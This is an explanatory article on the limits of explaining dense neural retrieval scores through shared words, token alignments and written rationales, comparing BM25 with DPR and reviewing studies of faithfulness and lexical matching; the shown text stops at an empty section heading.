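# Limits of surface-level explanations of neural retrieval: shared words, token alignments and written rationales

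## How a dense retriever scores a document, and what explaining the score means

Text retrieval is the task of ranking the documents in a collection by how well they answer a query. For decades, search systems did this by matching words, scoring each document only on the query words it contained. A dense retriever instead turns the query and each document into separate lists of numbers, called vectors or embeddings, and ranks the documents by comparing their vectors with the query's. Semantic search, question answering and chatbots that look up passages before replying all use such models.

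Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, illustrate the advantage of dense retrieval with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor Sala Baker, known for "portraying the villain Sauron". A word-matching system has trouble connecting "bad guy" with "villain", but a dense retriever can give the two similar vectors. Their model, DPR (Dense Passage Retriever), placed a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the classical word-matching formula. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, report a replication in which BM25 scored higher, at 62.9%, but still fell well short of DPR's 79.5%.

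A drawback of dense retrieval is that nobody can look at a vector and see why a document scored well. People therefore explain the result in other terms. They highlight the words that the query and passage share, draw lines between matching tokens, or ask a language model to write down why the passage fits. Any of these may give a sound reason to read the passage, but may not describe what produced the score. Checking whether it does requires some knowledge of how the score is computed.

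### From text to a score

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and looks up a starting vector for each. A neural network called the encoder then revises these vectors layer by layer, using information from the other tokens to update each one. By the last layer, "rings" in a passage on Tolkien has a different vector from "rings" in a passage on jewellery. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a match between two of these contextual vectors is not the same as a match between the two input words. Much of the information in the vector at a word's position may come from the words around it.

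A single-vector retriever has to reduce all the token vectors to one, a step called pooling. DPR keeps the vector of the CLS token, a marker placed at the start of every text that corresponds to no word in the text. In the BERT network that DPR uses, this vector has 768 numbers. Mean pooling instead averages the vectors of all tokens. The CLS vector owes its usefulness mainly to training. Lin and colleagues note that in Sentence-BERT, an early encoder for comparing sentences, it did worse than mean pooling before fine-tuning and almost as well afterwards.

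Retrievers built on generative language models, in which each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, often keep only the last token's vector. In the experiments of *M3DR* (2025), a retriever for images of document pages, this method scored 49.31 on a measure of ranking quality over the first five results, while averaging the token vectors scored 35.85. One likely reason is that averaging dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) mentions for another task. There is no natural choice of pooling method, and *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19.

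Retrievers usually compare the two resulting vectors with the dot product, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. For a toy query vector (0.6, 0.8) and a toy document vector (0.8, 0.6), this gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count. Both toy vectors have length 1, so their cosine is also 0.96. Doubling the document vector doubles the dot product to 1.92 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Many retrievers rescale every embedding to length 1, which makes the two measures identical. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) describes a current example, which uses the encoder BGE-M3 with CLS pooling to turn each text into a unit-length vector of 1,024 numbers and compares these vectors with the dot product.

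Mean pooling has an algebraic property that makes it look more transparent than it is. If the query has $m$ tokens with vectors $q_i$ and the document has $n$ tokens with vectors $d_j$, then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i q_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j d_j\Big)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_i\sum_j q_i\cdot d_j .$$

The score splits exactly into one term per token pair, but each term compares two contextual vectors, and the warning from Opitz and colleagues applies to all of them. If a retriever uses CLS pooling, its score cannot be split even this way.

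DPR encodes its 21 million Wikipedia passages before it receives any query, so each passage has the same vector for every query. Any information about a passage that affects its score must already be in that vector. A reranker is far slower, but it processes the query and document together and so doesn't have this restriction. An explanation that suits a reranker may therefore not suit a dense retriever.

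### What training rewards

The encoders learn from examples by contrastive training. Each example consists of a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). Training adjusts the encoders so as to reduce the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-}},$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the positive and the $s_j^-$ are the scores of the negatives. Suppose the positive scores 5 and two negatives score 3 and 2. The fraction is then 0.84 and the loss 0.17. If the positive rises to 7, the loss falls to about 0.02. If all three scores rise by 100, the loss does not change at all. Training therefore settles how documents stand relative to one another for a query, and a single score in isolation means little. *RocketQA* (2020), a later retriever of the same type, states the objective in just these terms: positive pairs should have higher similarity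 than negative pairs. No term in the formula refers to a reason. Two encoders that separate positives from negatives equally well have the same loss, even if one relies on the subject of the passage and the other on proper names.

Which features help the encoder during training depends on the examples. DPR's best configuration trains on batches of 128 questions. Each question's negatives are the other questions' positives, together with one passage per question that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. (*Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) counts 255 effective negatives per question.) A shared topic word is enough to distinguish the positive from a passage on an unrelated subject, but not from the BM25 negative, which contains most of the question's words. The BM25 negatives therefore seem to discourage word matching. But for three of DPR's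 five datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues had no annotated passages, so they used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer as the positive, which favours passages that share the question's words. The loss does not show which regularity in these examples the encoder ended up using.

### BM25, where the shared words are the whole explanation

BM25 makes a useful contrast because its score has no hidden part. In the version that Lin and colleagues give, a document $d$ receives for a query $q$

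$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)} .$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ that occur in both the query and the document. The logarithm gives rarer words more weight, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word. The fraction after it increases with $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but each repetition adds less than the one before. The document's length is $l_d$, and the average length is $L$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how quickly the effect of repetition levels off and how strongly length affects the score. Karpukhin and colleagues tuned them to 0.9 and 0.4.

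In an imagined collection of one million passages, "bad" occurs in 20,000, "guy" in 5,000, "lord" in 2,000 and "rings" in 1,000. With natural logarithms, their rarity weights are 3.9, 5.3, 6.2 and 6.9. The second factor equals exactly 1 for a word that occurs once in a passage of average length, so the score of such a passage for the question about the bad guy in Lord of the Rings, ignoring function words, is the sum of the weights of the words they share. If the Sala Baker passage has average length, it scores 6.2 + 6.9 = 13.1 for "lord" and "rings". Its word "villain" adds nothing because the question doesn't contain it. A second passage of the same length, about a costume drama in which the bad guy is a feudal lord, scores 3.9 + 5.3 + 6.2 = 15.4. It ranks higher, although it is useless to the person asking.

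BM25 ranks the passages in the wrong order, but each score can be explained completely because the weights of the shared words add up to it with no remainder. These weights also let us predict how a change to the text would affect the ranking. If "rings" occurred three times in the first passage at unchanged length, its contribution would rise from 6.9 to 10.1, the total would rise to 16.3, and the order would flip. The explanation only needs to specify which version of BM25 was used. Lin and colleagues describe BM25 as a family of related formulas and point to two "BM25" rankings of the same collection that scored 0.186 and 0.165 on the same measure.

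BM25 can also be written as a dot product between vectors that have one coordinate for each word of the vocabulary and are zero nearly everywhere, so each coordinate corresponds to a word. The 768 coordinates of a DPR embedding do not correspond to words, and the toy vectors from above show how little we can learn from them individually. If we rotate both vectors by the same angle until the query lies along the first axis, the query becomes (1, 0), the document becomes (0.96, −0.28), and the score is still 0.96. Each coordinate contributed half the score before the rotation, but the first contributes all of it afterwards. Applying the same rotation to every query and document vector leaves all the scores unchanged, and so the training loss is unchanged too. A claim that some coordinate "accounts for" half a score therefore depends partly on the choice of axes.

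Even so, some directions in the embedding space may well correspond to properties a person would recognise. Researchers look for them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a combination of a few features. But researchers have to discover and then check what these directions mean, whereas each part of a BM25 score comes from a known word. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) still describes the semantic factors behind dense retrieval scores as opaque.

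### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks why a search returned a particular document may want to know why it is relevant. The answer depends on the document and the person's need. Any reader of Tolkien can explain why the Sala Baker passage is relevant (it identifies the villain), and that explanation would still be true if the retriever had ranked the passage last.

Or the person may want to know why the document got its score. This is a question about the encoders, and the true answer may have nothing to do with relevance. For example, the passage might score well because it is short, or because it mentions a name that often appeared in positive training passages. Lin and colleagues describe the similarity function as "merely a proxy" for relevance. When the proxy works, an answer to the first question will often resemble an answer to the second, which makes it easy to present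 one as the other.

A third question is why the document ranks above a particular competitor, and this can have its own answer. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call explanations of a single score pointwise and explanations of the order between two documents pairwise; a listwise explanation covers the whole top of a ranking. In the BM25 example, "lord" supplies nearly half of the Sala Baker passage's score, so a pointwise explanation has to include it. But it adds the same amount to the costume drama's score, so it doesn't affect their order. "Bad" and "guy" together add 9.2 points and "rings" only 6.9, and this difference decides the order. For a dense retriever, the pairwise question is often the better one, because contrastive training gives meaning to the differences between scores but hardly any to their absolute size.

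### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

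A contrived ranker shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose it sorts passages by length, shortest first, and the Sala Baker passage ranks first. The explanation "it names the villain of the Lord of the Rings" is plausible, and true of the passage, but has nothing to do with the ranking. The explanation "it is the shortest passage in the collection" is completely faithful, but no user would accept it as a reason to think the passage relevant. A person who saw only the question, the top passage and the two explanations would choose the unfaithful one.

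For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users do better with explanations does not test faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model did. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so a critic can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input.

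### Four ways to test an explanation

Since people cannot see faithfulness, researchers test it indirectly: they treat an explanation as a claim and check what follows from it.

The oldest check on an explanation is to delete the words it names. If "villain" and "Sauron" raised the score, removing them should lower it. The literature calls this property comprehensiveness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts a success when removing the $k$ most important parts changes the model's prediction, and averages over different values of $k$. That suits a classifier, whose label either changes or does not. A retriever's score changes a little whichever words are removed, so the drop has to exceed the drop from deleting equally many other words, or change the document's rank. A drop of that size shows that the score depended on those words being in the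 text. The main problem is that deletion leaves broken sentences of a kind that was rare in the encoder's training data, and the broken grammar itself may change the vector. The absence of a drop is also weak evidence that a word didn't matter, because "Sauron" alone may keep the score high after "villain" is deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this second problem to an assumption behind word-by-word importance scores, which they decline to endorse, that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another.

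The reverse procedure keeps only the words the explanation names. If "villain Sauron Lord Rings" alone scores as high as the full passage, those words are sufficient for the score. They may not be what produced the full passage's score, because several subsets may each suffice. The fragment is also even less like normal text than the passage with a gap, and mean pooling gives it an unfair advantage, because four words that were a small part of the average now make up all of it. Both procedures also depend on how much text an explanation names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore equalises the number of altered tokens before it compares single-word explanations with those that name longer spans.

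Editing one property of the text while keeping it readable is closer to a controlled experiment. Replacing "villain" with "antagonist" changes the word but keeps nearly the same meaning, while replacing it with "hero" changes the meaning but keeps the sentence structure. If a difference in score recurs across many such pairs, that is good evidence that the edited property affects the score. But an edit seldom changes only one property. "Antagonist" is also rarer and more formal than "villain", and it may split into more tokens. The method also tests only the properties that someone thought to edit.

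Other methods start with a desired change in rank and search for an edit that produces it. Saha and colleagues describe a method by Xu and colleagues (2024) that picks out important words in the query, has a language model propose replacements, and continues until a lower-ranked document overtakes a higher one. The method doesn't limit how many words it replaces, so the final query may have an entirely different meaning. Cai and colleagues avoid awkward wording by changing the document's embedding directly, but this may produce a vector that no real text would have.

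Another approach is to build a simpler model that people can understand and check whether it reproduces the retriever's ranking. Saha and colleagues give the example of explaining a neural ranker as BM25 run on a list of terms in place of the query. Researchers call the degree of agreement fidelity and often measure it by rank correlation. High fidelity shows that the simple model predicts the ranking on the queries tried, which is useful. Concluding that both models work the same way requires a further assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is doubtful because related words tend to appear together in texts. Passages about Sauron, for example, tend to contain the word "Mordor", so BM25 with "Mordor" on its list might closely match a dense ranking even if the encoder would score the same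 passages as highly without the word. Low fidelity is easier to interpret, because a simple model that often gets the order wrong cannot fully explain the ranking.

None of these is the accepted standard. In *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) identified the evaluation of explanations as a common concern in the field. Saha and colleagues report that participants in a 2025 workshop on the subject still acknowledged that there was no definitive framework. Of the four, the controlled edit supports the strongest causal claim, if the edit is clean and repeated over many texts.

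### The surface explanations

Three kinds of explanation are given in terms of visible text, and each is produced differently. Highlighting shared words requires no access to the retriever, because a program simply marks the words that the query and document have in common, as it would for BM25. Token alignments and attributions use the model. Late-interaction models such as ColBERT keep one vector per token and build the score from each query token's best match in the document, so those matches can be displayed. For a single-vector retriever, attribution methods calculate afterwards how much of the score to assign to each token or pair of tokens. A rationale is a written statement of why the document is relevant, usually produced by a language model, though some of the literature uses the word for a short excerpt that suffices for the model's prediction. If a separate model writes the statement,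 it may have had access only to the query and the document, not the vectors. Jacovi and Goldberg use nearly this case, a text generator that learned from human-written explanations, as their example of an explanation in which plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

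## Explaining a score by the words that query and document share

Many search pages bold the query's words wherever they occur in a result. For the question about the bad guy in Lord of the Rings, such a page would bold "lord" and "rings" in the Sala Baker passage. These two words and their weights fully explain a BM25 score, but the page would look the same if DPR had produced the ranking.

The highlights can help to explain DPR's score only if dense retrievers respond to shared words, and there is good evidence that they do.

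### The case for shared words

A dense retriever can return a passage that shares no words with the query, which BM25 cannot do. In *Are We There Yet?*, Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They ran nearly 49,000 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of about nine million web passages, and counted the word pieces that each query shared with its top result. The first of the three models they compared was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with no training for retrieval. Its top passage shared no word pieces with the query for 46.5% of the queries, and only one for another 30%. Annotators checked a sample of 100 of these cases and found no relevant passages.

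Training for retrieval almost eliminated top passages that had no match with the query. A model with ordinary fine-tuning returned such a passage for 163 queries (0.33%). TAS-Balanced, which was trained with a more elaborate method, did so for only 37, or about 0.08% (the paper gives 0.01%, apparently by mistake). Annotators judged 62% of the passages in these 37 cases relevant, so a missing match usually did not mean that retrieval had failed.

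Trained models nearly always return passages that share words with the query, although the contrastive loss doesn't require this. A model that responded only to meaning might do the same, since a passage that answers a question usually repeats some of its words. The count of such passages is also generous, because any shared word piece is enough, even "the". The overlap means that a good retriever's top result will almost always contain words to highlight, but it doesn't show that those words caused the passage to rank first.

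The relation extends beyond the top result. *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes* (2021) mentions a positive correlation between dense scores and word-based scores, and uses this correlation to approximate the highest dense score in a list.

More direct evidence comes from the embeddings. Before DPR's training, its encoders were copies of BERT, which had learned to guess hidden words in a text. BERT makes these guesses with a word-prediction layer, which turns the vector $h$ at a hidden word's position into a probability for every token $i$ in the vocabulary:

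$$P(i\mid h)=\frac{e^{v_i\cdot g(h)}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot g(h)}} .$$

Here $v_i$ is a fixed vector for token $i$, and $g$ is a small learned transformation. DPR does not use this layer, and its training leaves the layer unchanged. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) applied the layer from the original BERT to DPR's finished embeddings without further training. This gives a ranked list of words for each question and each passage, which they call a vocabulary projection.

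These lists are easy to read. For the question "where do the great lakes meet the ocean", the list begins with "lakes", "lake", "shore" and "ocean". The list for the passage that answers it begins with "lakes", "lake", "the" and "canada". There was little reason to expect such readable lists, because the encoders had changed since the layer was trained on their output, and the layer had only received vectors for single hidden words, not for whole texts.

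Ram and colleagues then measured where the tokens shared by question and passage rank in these lists, using the Natural Questions development set and excluding function words and punctuation. After DPR's training, 63% of the shared tokens were in the top 20 of the question's list and 53% were in the top 20 of the passage's. For plain BERT, before that training, the figures were 16% and 8%. For 71% of the questions, the first token in the question's list appeared in both the question and the passage.

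The result for passages is the more remarkable of the two because the passage encoder has no access to the question. A passage of a hundred words contains many tokens that could rank first in its list. Ram and colleagues scored each token by one divided by its rank, so first place counts 1 and tenth place 0.1. The average score was 0.03 for all passage tokens but 0.26 for those that also occurred in the question. The encoder evidently learned during training which words of a passage people are likely to ask about.

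The question lists also contain words that are not in the question. For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?" the list includes "justices" and the answer, "nine". Almost 14% of the top-five tokens in these lists occur in the relevant passage but not in the question. Search engineers have long added such words to queries by hand or by rule, a technique called query expansion. DPR seems to have learned something similar. If so, highlighting only the shared words leaves out part of what the two vectors have in common.

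The lists may also help to explain failures. DPR does badly on simple questions about rare people and places, such as "Where was Michael Jack born?". The passage that answers this question has "Michael Jack" in its title, but "michael" appears far down the passage's list, and DPR fails to retrieve the passage. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. To test whether it is common, they selected questions for which BM25 ranked a correct passage in its top five, to ensure that question and passage shared many words. In each pair, they looked at the shared token that ranked lowest in the lists. This token was typically much further down when DPR missed the passage than when it found it.

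### A readout of the embedding, not a step in the score

DPR computes its score as the dot product $e_q\cdot e_p$ of the query and passage embeddings. Researchers apply the word-prediction layer only afterwards, to examine what the embeddings contain, so it has no effect on the score.

The rotation from the comparison with BM25 would leave all of DPR's scores unchanged, but the word-prediction layer would print nonsense because it would not be rotated with the embeddings. The word lists are presumably readable because DPR started as BERT and its training did not move the embeddings too far from those the layer was trained on. A layer rotated to match could recover the words, so the information about them is still there. The rotation shows only that an embedding can work for retrieval whether or not its word list makes sense.

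A word list also doesn't show how much each word contributes to the dot product. Suppose a toy layer has two words, and its output for "lakes" is the first coordinate of an embedding, its output for "river" is the second, and the third is unused. If the query is (2, 1, 3) and two passages are (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3), all three have the same word list, "lakes" followed by "river". But the first passage scores 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 and the second scores 4 + 1 − 9 = −4, and the whole difference comes from the unused coordinate. BERT's real layer has about 30,000 tokens for 768 coordinates, so its full output probably reflects nearly every direction to some extent, but a list of 20 tokens omits most of that output.

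The 71% figure shows that information about shared words is prominent in DPR's embeddings. Shared words therefore probably matter to the score, but Ram and colleagues did not remove a word's information from an embedding and recompute the score. Their finding on token amnesia is also a correlation, as they acknowledge. A name's rarity in the training data could well cause both a poor place in the list and a low score, without the first causing the second.

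They did test one intervention, a repair they call lexical enrichment. For every token in the vocabulary, they searched for a vector that makes the word-prediction layer output that token. They then averaged these vectors over the tokens of a text, giving rare tokens more weight, rescaled the average to length 1, and added it to the text's embedding with a weight $\lambda$. With this change, DPR placed an answer in its top 20 for 65.4% of the questions in EntityQuestions, up from 49.7%, while BM25 did so for 71.4%. DPR's average nDCG@10 on the BEIR benchmark rose from 21.4 to 26.4.

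This looks like proof that the forgotten words had caused the failures, but the algebra allows another reading. If $\ell_q$ and $\ell_p$ are the vectors added to query and passage, the new score is

$$(e_q+\lambda\ell_q)\cdot(e_p+\lambda\ell_p)=e_q\cdot e_p+\lambda\,(e_q\cdot\ell_p+\ell_q\cdot e_p)+\lambda^2\,\ell_q\cdot\ell_p .$$

The last term compares two weighted collections of words, much as BM25 does, without using DPR's embeddings. With the value $\lambda=5$ used for DPR, its weight in the score is 25. Some of the improvement may therefore come from word matching added alongside DPR. The published ablations vary how the added vectors are built but do not separate these terms. The repair shows that DPR's scores lacked useful information about words, which is a good reason to combine it with word matching. A direct test of the explanation would change only the information about one word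 in the embedding, which is close to what researchers attempt with sparse autoencoders.

### A highlighted word can count for more or less than it seems

Bold type gives every shared word the same prominence, and readers tend to judge for themselves how much each one matters. In the query "does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia", most people would assume that "legionella" matters most. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, checked whether retrievers also treat such words as more important.

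They used a classical measure of how well a word separates relevant documents from the rest. If a share $p$ of the relevant documents and a share $r$ of the others contain the word, its weight is

$$\log\frac{p\,(1-r)}{(1-p)\,r} .$$

A word that occurs in 90% of the relevant documents but only 0.1% of the others has a weight of 9.1 (with natural logarithms), while a word equally common in both has a weight of 0. Formal and colleagues calculated this weight twice for each query word, first using the documents that human assessors had judged relevant and then treating a retriever's first 100 results as the relevant ones. If the second weight is lower, the retriever returns too few documents containing the word.

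The word "legionella" has a weight of 14.85 based on the assessors' judgements. Its weight is similar in BM25's results (15.08) but much lower in a standard single-vector retriever's results (10.63). Both retrievers might return the same passage with "legionella" in bold, but the word does much less to distinguish the single-vector retriever's results from the rest of the collection.

Over all the words in 97 queries from the same collection as the training data, this standard retriever fell short by 0.26 on average, and TAS-Balanced by only 0.07. On two collections from other fields, medicine and finance, the shortfalls grew to 0.38 and 0.17, while BM25 overshot by 0.83. Every neural model had trouble with words that appeared in fewer than ten of the more than 500,000 training queries. This included the late-interaction model ColBERT, although *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (2020), an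 earlier study by the same three authors, had found that it relies on exact matches for important terms.

This can be reconciled with the results of Hofstätter and colleagues, who found TAS-Balanced ahead of word-based systems even on queries with very rare words. They tested it on the kind of queries it was trained on, where Formal and colleagues also found hardly any shortfall. The two studies also measure different things, since a top result can share several words with the query and still lack the important one. Together, they suggest that the meaning of a highlight depends on the retriever, the collection and how often the word occurred in training, none of which the reader of a search page can see.

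### Finding a BM25 query with the same results

We can also look for a word-based model that reproduces the whole ranking, rather than marking words in a single document. In *Explain like I am BM25*, Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023) search for an "equivalent query", a list of words for which BM25 returns as nearly as possible the same ten passages that the neural model returned for the original query. If BM25 gives the same results with a handful of known words, the neural model may have based its ranking on those words.

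The method collects candidate words from the neural model's top ten passages. Starting from an empty query, it repeatedly adds or removes a word, runs BM25, and compares the result with the neural ranking. It continues from the best query found so far, and can return to an earlier one if further changes bring no improvement. The search may drop words from the original query.

For the query "what is the most popular food in switzerland", the equivalent query for the reranker MonoT5 consisted of the stems of "dish", "food", "include", "serve", "Switzerland" and "vacherin". For a system that combines BERT-weighted word search with ColBERT, the equivalent query contained "appenzel" instead of "vacherin". Vacherin and Appenzeller are both Swiss cheeses, and Llordes and colleagues take the difference to show that the two systems relied on different concepts.

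The average Jaccard overlap between the top ten passages from ANCE, a single-vector retriever, and those from BM25 was 0.15 with the original queries and 0.50 with the new ones. Jaccard overlap is the number of passages on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so the lists shared two or three passages with the original queries and six or seven with the new ones. Rank-biased overlap, which also takes account of order and gives the top places more weight, rose from 0.10 to 0.50. The figures for ColBERT and MonoT5 were similar, and the highest rank-biased overlap for any model was 0.52. The new queries also improved BM25's search results, raising its nDCG@10 from 0.46 to 0.60, compared with 0.65 for ANCE.

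These are large improvements over the original query, but about a third of ANCE's first page remains unexplained. The agreement on the rest is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method chooses words to fit the same ten passages it then uses to measure the fit. Like "Mordor" in the Tolkien example, "vacherin" may only help BM25 pick out a passage that MonoT5 would have ranked as highly without the word. Similarly, nDCG@10 improves because a query built from the words of ten good passages tends to find good passages.

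One of the published successes illustrates the problem. For the query "what is durable medical equipment consist of", the method found the words "medic consist equip item patient", and BM25 used them to return the same ten passages as MonoT5. Llordes and colleagues regard this as an effective explanation of how MonoT5 understood the query. But the list leaves out "durable", and that doesn't show that MonoT5 ignored the word. A ranking model also decides the order of passages, and BM25 must have ordered these ten very differently from MonoT5, since the rank-biased overlap was only 0.21.

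The explanation also depends on the search procedure. A simpler procedure that always follows the best branch and never goes back reached an overlap of only 0.31 for ANCE. Two procedures can thus give different word lists for the same model and query. A stricter test would find the words using one part of a ranking and check them on another, or delete "vacherin" from the passage and see whether the neural score falls.

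### Rebuilding a ranking from classical rules

Researchers have written down many rules, called axioms, that a sensible ranking should follow. One is that if two documents are the same length, the one that contains the query words more often should rank higher. Others concern document length, how close together the query words appear, or whether a document contains all of them. In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a neural ranking they could reproduce with 20 of these axioms.

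For every pair of documents, each rule gives one of three outputs: the first document should rank higher, the second should, or the rule doesn't apply. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, learns to predict from these 20 outputs which document the ranker placed higher. Fidelity is the share of pairs not used in training that the forest orders the same way as the ranker. Guessing would give 0.50, and on randomly shuffled rankings the method stayed below 0.52. Völske and colleagues used 100 queries on each of two collections, the news archive Robust04 and the web documents of MS MARCO. The figures below come from training a separate forest for each query, which generally worked best.

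| Ranker | Type | Robust04 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word-based | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| TF-IDF | word-based | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| PL2 | word-based | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MatchPyramid | neural | 0.67 | – |
| DRMM | neural | 0.68 | – |
| PACRR-DRMM | neural | 0.72 | – |
| BERT-3S | neural | – | 0.61 |
| DAI-MaxP | neural | – | 0.59 |

The five neural models compare query and document directly, so the results apply to dense retrievers only by analogy. The rules seem to explain neural rankers about as well as classical ones, but mainly because they explain the classical ones badly. BM25 uses only word counts, word rarity and document length, yet the rules still get a quarter of its pairs wrong on Robust04 and more than a third on MS MARCO. We therefore can't take an unexplained pair as a sign that the ranker understood something beyond the words.

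Part of the trouble is that the rules seldom apply. Many require two documents of nearly equal length, and even with a 10% tolerance, only about 7% of Robust04 pairs met this condition for the word-frequency rules. Many unexplained pairs are also near ties. When the ranker's two scores were almost equal, the forest did little better than guessing, and its accuracy rose with the gap between the scores. The order of near ties may depend on details that no general rule would capture and that a user would hardly care about.

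In a further experiment, Völske and colleagues added the preferences of the other classical rankers to the 20 rules, so that the forest could use, for instance, the order given by TF-IDF and PL2 to predict the order given by BM25. Fidelity rose above 99% for the classical rankers, but only moderately for the neural rankers. The extra inputs supplied almost everything that the rules had missed about classical word matching, so much of what remained unexplained in the neural rankings must have another source. The experiment can't show whether that source is meaning or some use of the words that no classical formula makes.

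Even when the forest gets a pair right, its explanation can name the wrong cause. For the pairs with the largest score gaps under PL2, two of the three most useful rules were semantic-similarity rules, which favour documents with words related in meaning to the query words. PL2 scores only exact matches. The rules worked because documents full of a query word also tend to contain related words. We can see the error here because we know PL2's formula, but we could not do so with a neural ranker. Völske and colleagues concede that the reason such explanations work can be "somewhat incidental" to the ranker's actual criteria.

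### What happens when the shared wording changes

Every study so far used texts as they were, so relevance and shared words were correlated. A study of classical Arabic poetry partly separates the two, because a poem's figurative wording is often far from the way a reader would describe the poem. *What the Query Remembers* (Zouak, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with nine dense encoders on two collections. Each collection has about 250 queries, and each query describes one particular poem. The queries often quote remembered words in the Fann or Flop collection and mostly describe the poem's subject in Diwan.

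In one experiment, Zouak and colleagues kept the queries the same but replaced each verse in the index with a short prose explanation written by a language model. This changed both the words each query shared with the right poem and the similarity of their embeddings. For each query, they recorded these two changes and the change in retrieval success. On Diwan, the change in BM25's success had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the change in word overlap and 0.35 with the change in embedding similarity. For all nine dense encoders, the correlation with embedding similarity was the higher of the two. For the strongest encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the correlations were 0.17 for word overlap and 0.32 for embedding similarity.

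Word overlap was the better predictor only for BM25, though it had some predictive value for every system. The result has several weaknesses. On Fann or Flop, it holds for eight of the nine encoders, with a near tie for the ninth. A single encoder, gte, supplied the embedding similarity for all systems, so gte's own high correlation, 0.60, is not independent evidence. Some correlation is also to be expected when closeness in one embedding space is used to predict the results of systems that rank by closeness in another. Zouak and colleagues also report that more capable encoders depended less on word overlap, but this trend rests on nine data points and appears only on Diwan. Finally, they did not measure the score itself, only whether the right poem reached the top results.

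Two other experiments on Fann or Flop changed the queries. In one, a co-author rewrote the quoted words in 79 queries, keeping the information need and any proper names. The share of queries with the right poem in the top five fell from 100% to 65% for BM25, from 86% to 67% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and from 79% to 41% for gte, a larger drop than BM25's. Since the target poems stayed the same, this is fairly strong evidence that literal wording affects dense retrieval and that the effect varies greatly between encoders.

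In the other experiment, Zouak and colleagues took 164 queries without quotations and appended half a verse from the poem in question. BM25 gained 38 percentage points whether the half-verse came from the opening, the middle or the end, and found every poem. Qwen3-Embedding-8B gained 23 points from an opening half-verse but only 13 from a final one. The encoder jina-v3 gained 26 points from an opening half-verse and lost 2 from a final one. A program that highlights shared words would have marked all the added words in every case, but the dense encoders' results depended on which half-verse was added. Word overlap can therefore correlate with a dense retriever's scores without determining them.

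## What changes the score when the shared words stay the same

Adding other text around the shared words is the simplest way to change a dense retriever's score without changing the words themselves. Suppose a retriever with mean pooling gives a query the vector (1, 0). Document A is a single sentence that matches the query and also has the vector (1, 0). Document B contains the same sentence and three more on an unrelated subject, each with the vector (0, 1), so its average is (0.25, 0.75). Document A has a cosine of 1 with the query, and document B has 0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.75²), or about 0.32. A program that highlights shared words would mark the same words in both documents.

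The toy example leaves out contextual encoding. In a real encoder, adding three sentences after the matching one would change the matching sentence's token vectors. These vectors might shift towards the new subject and lower the score further, or increase in length and count for more in the average.

Still, we can compare the toy model's predictions with real retrievers. Extra text should lower the score. A second matching sentence should raise it again, because document B's average would become (0.4, 0.6) and its cosine 0.55. Moving the matching sentence from first to last should make no difference, because an average doesn't depend on order. The first two predictions hold up well in experiments, but the third fails.

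### Pairs of documents that differ in one property

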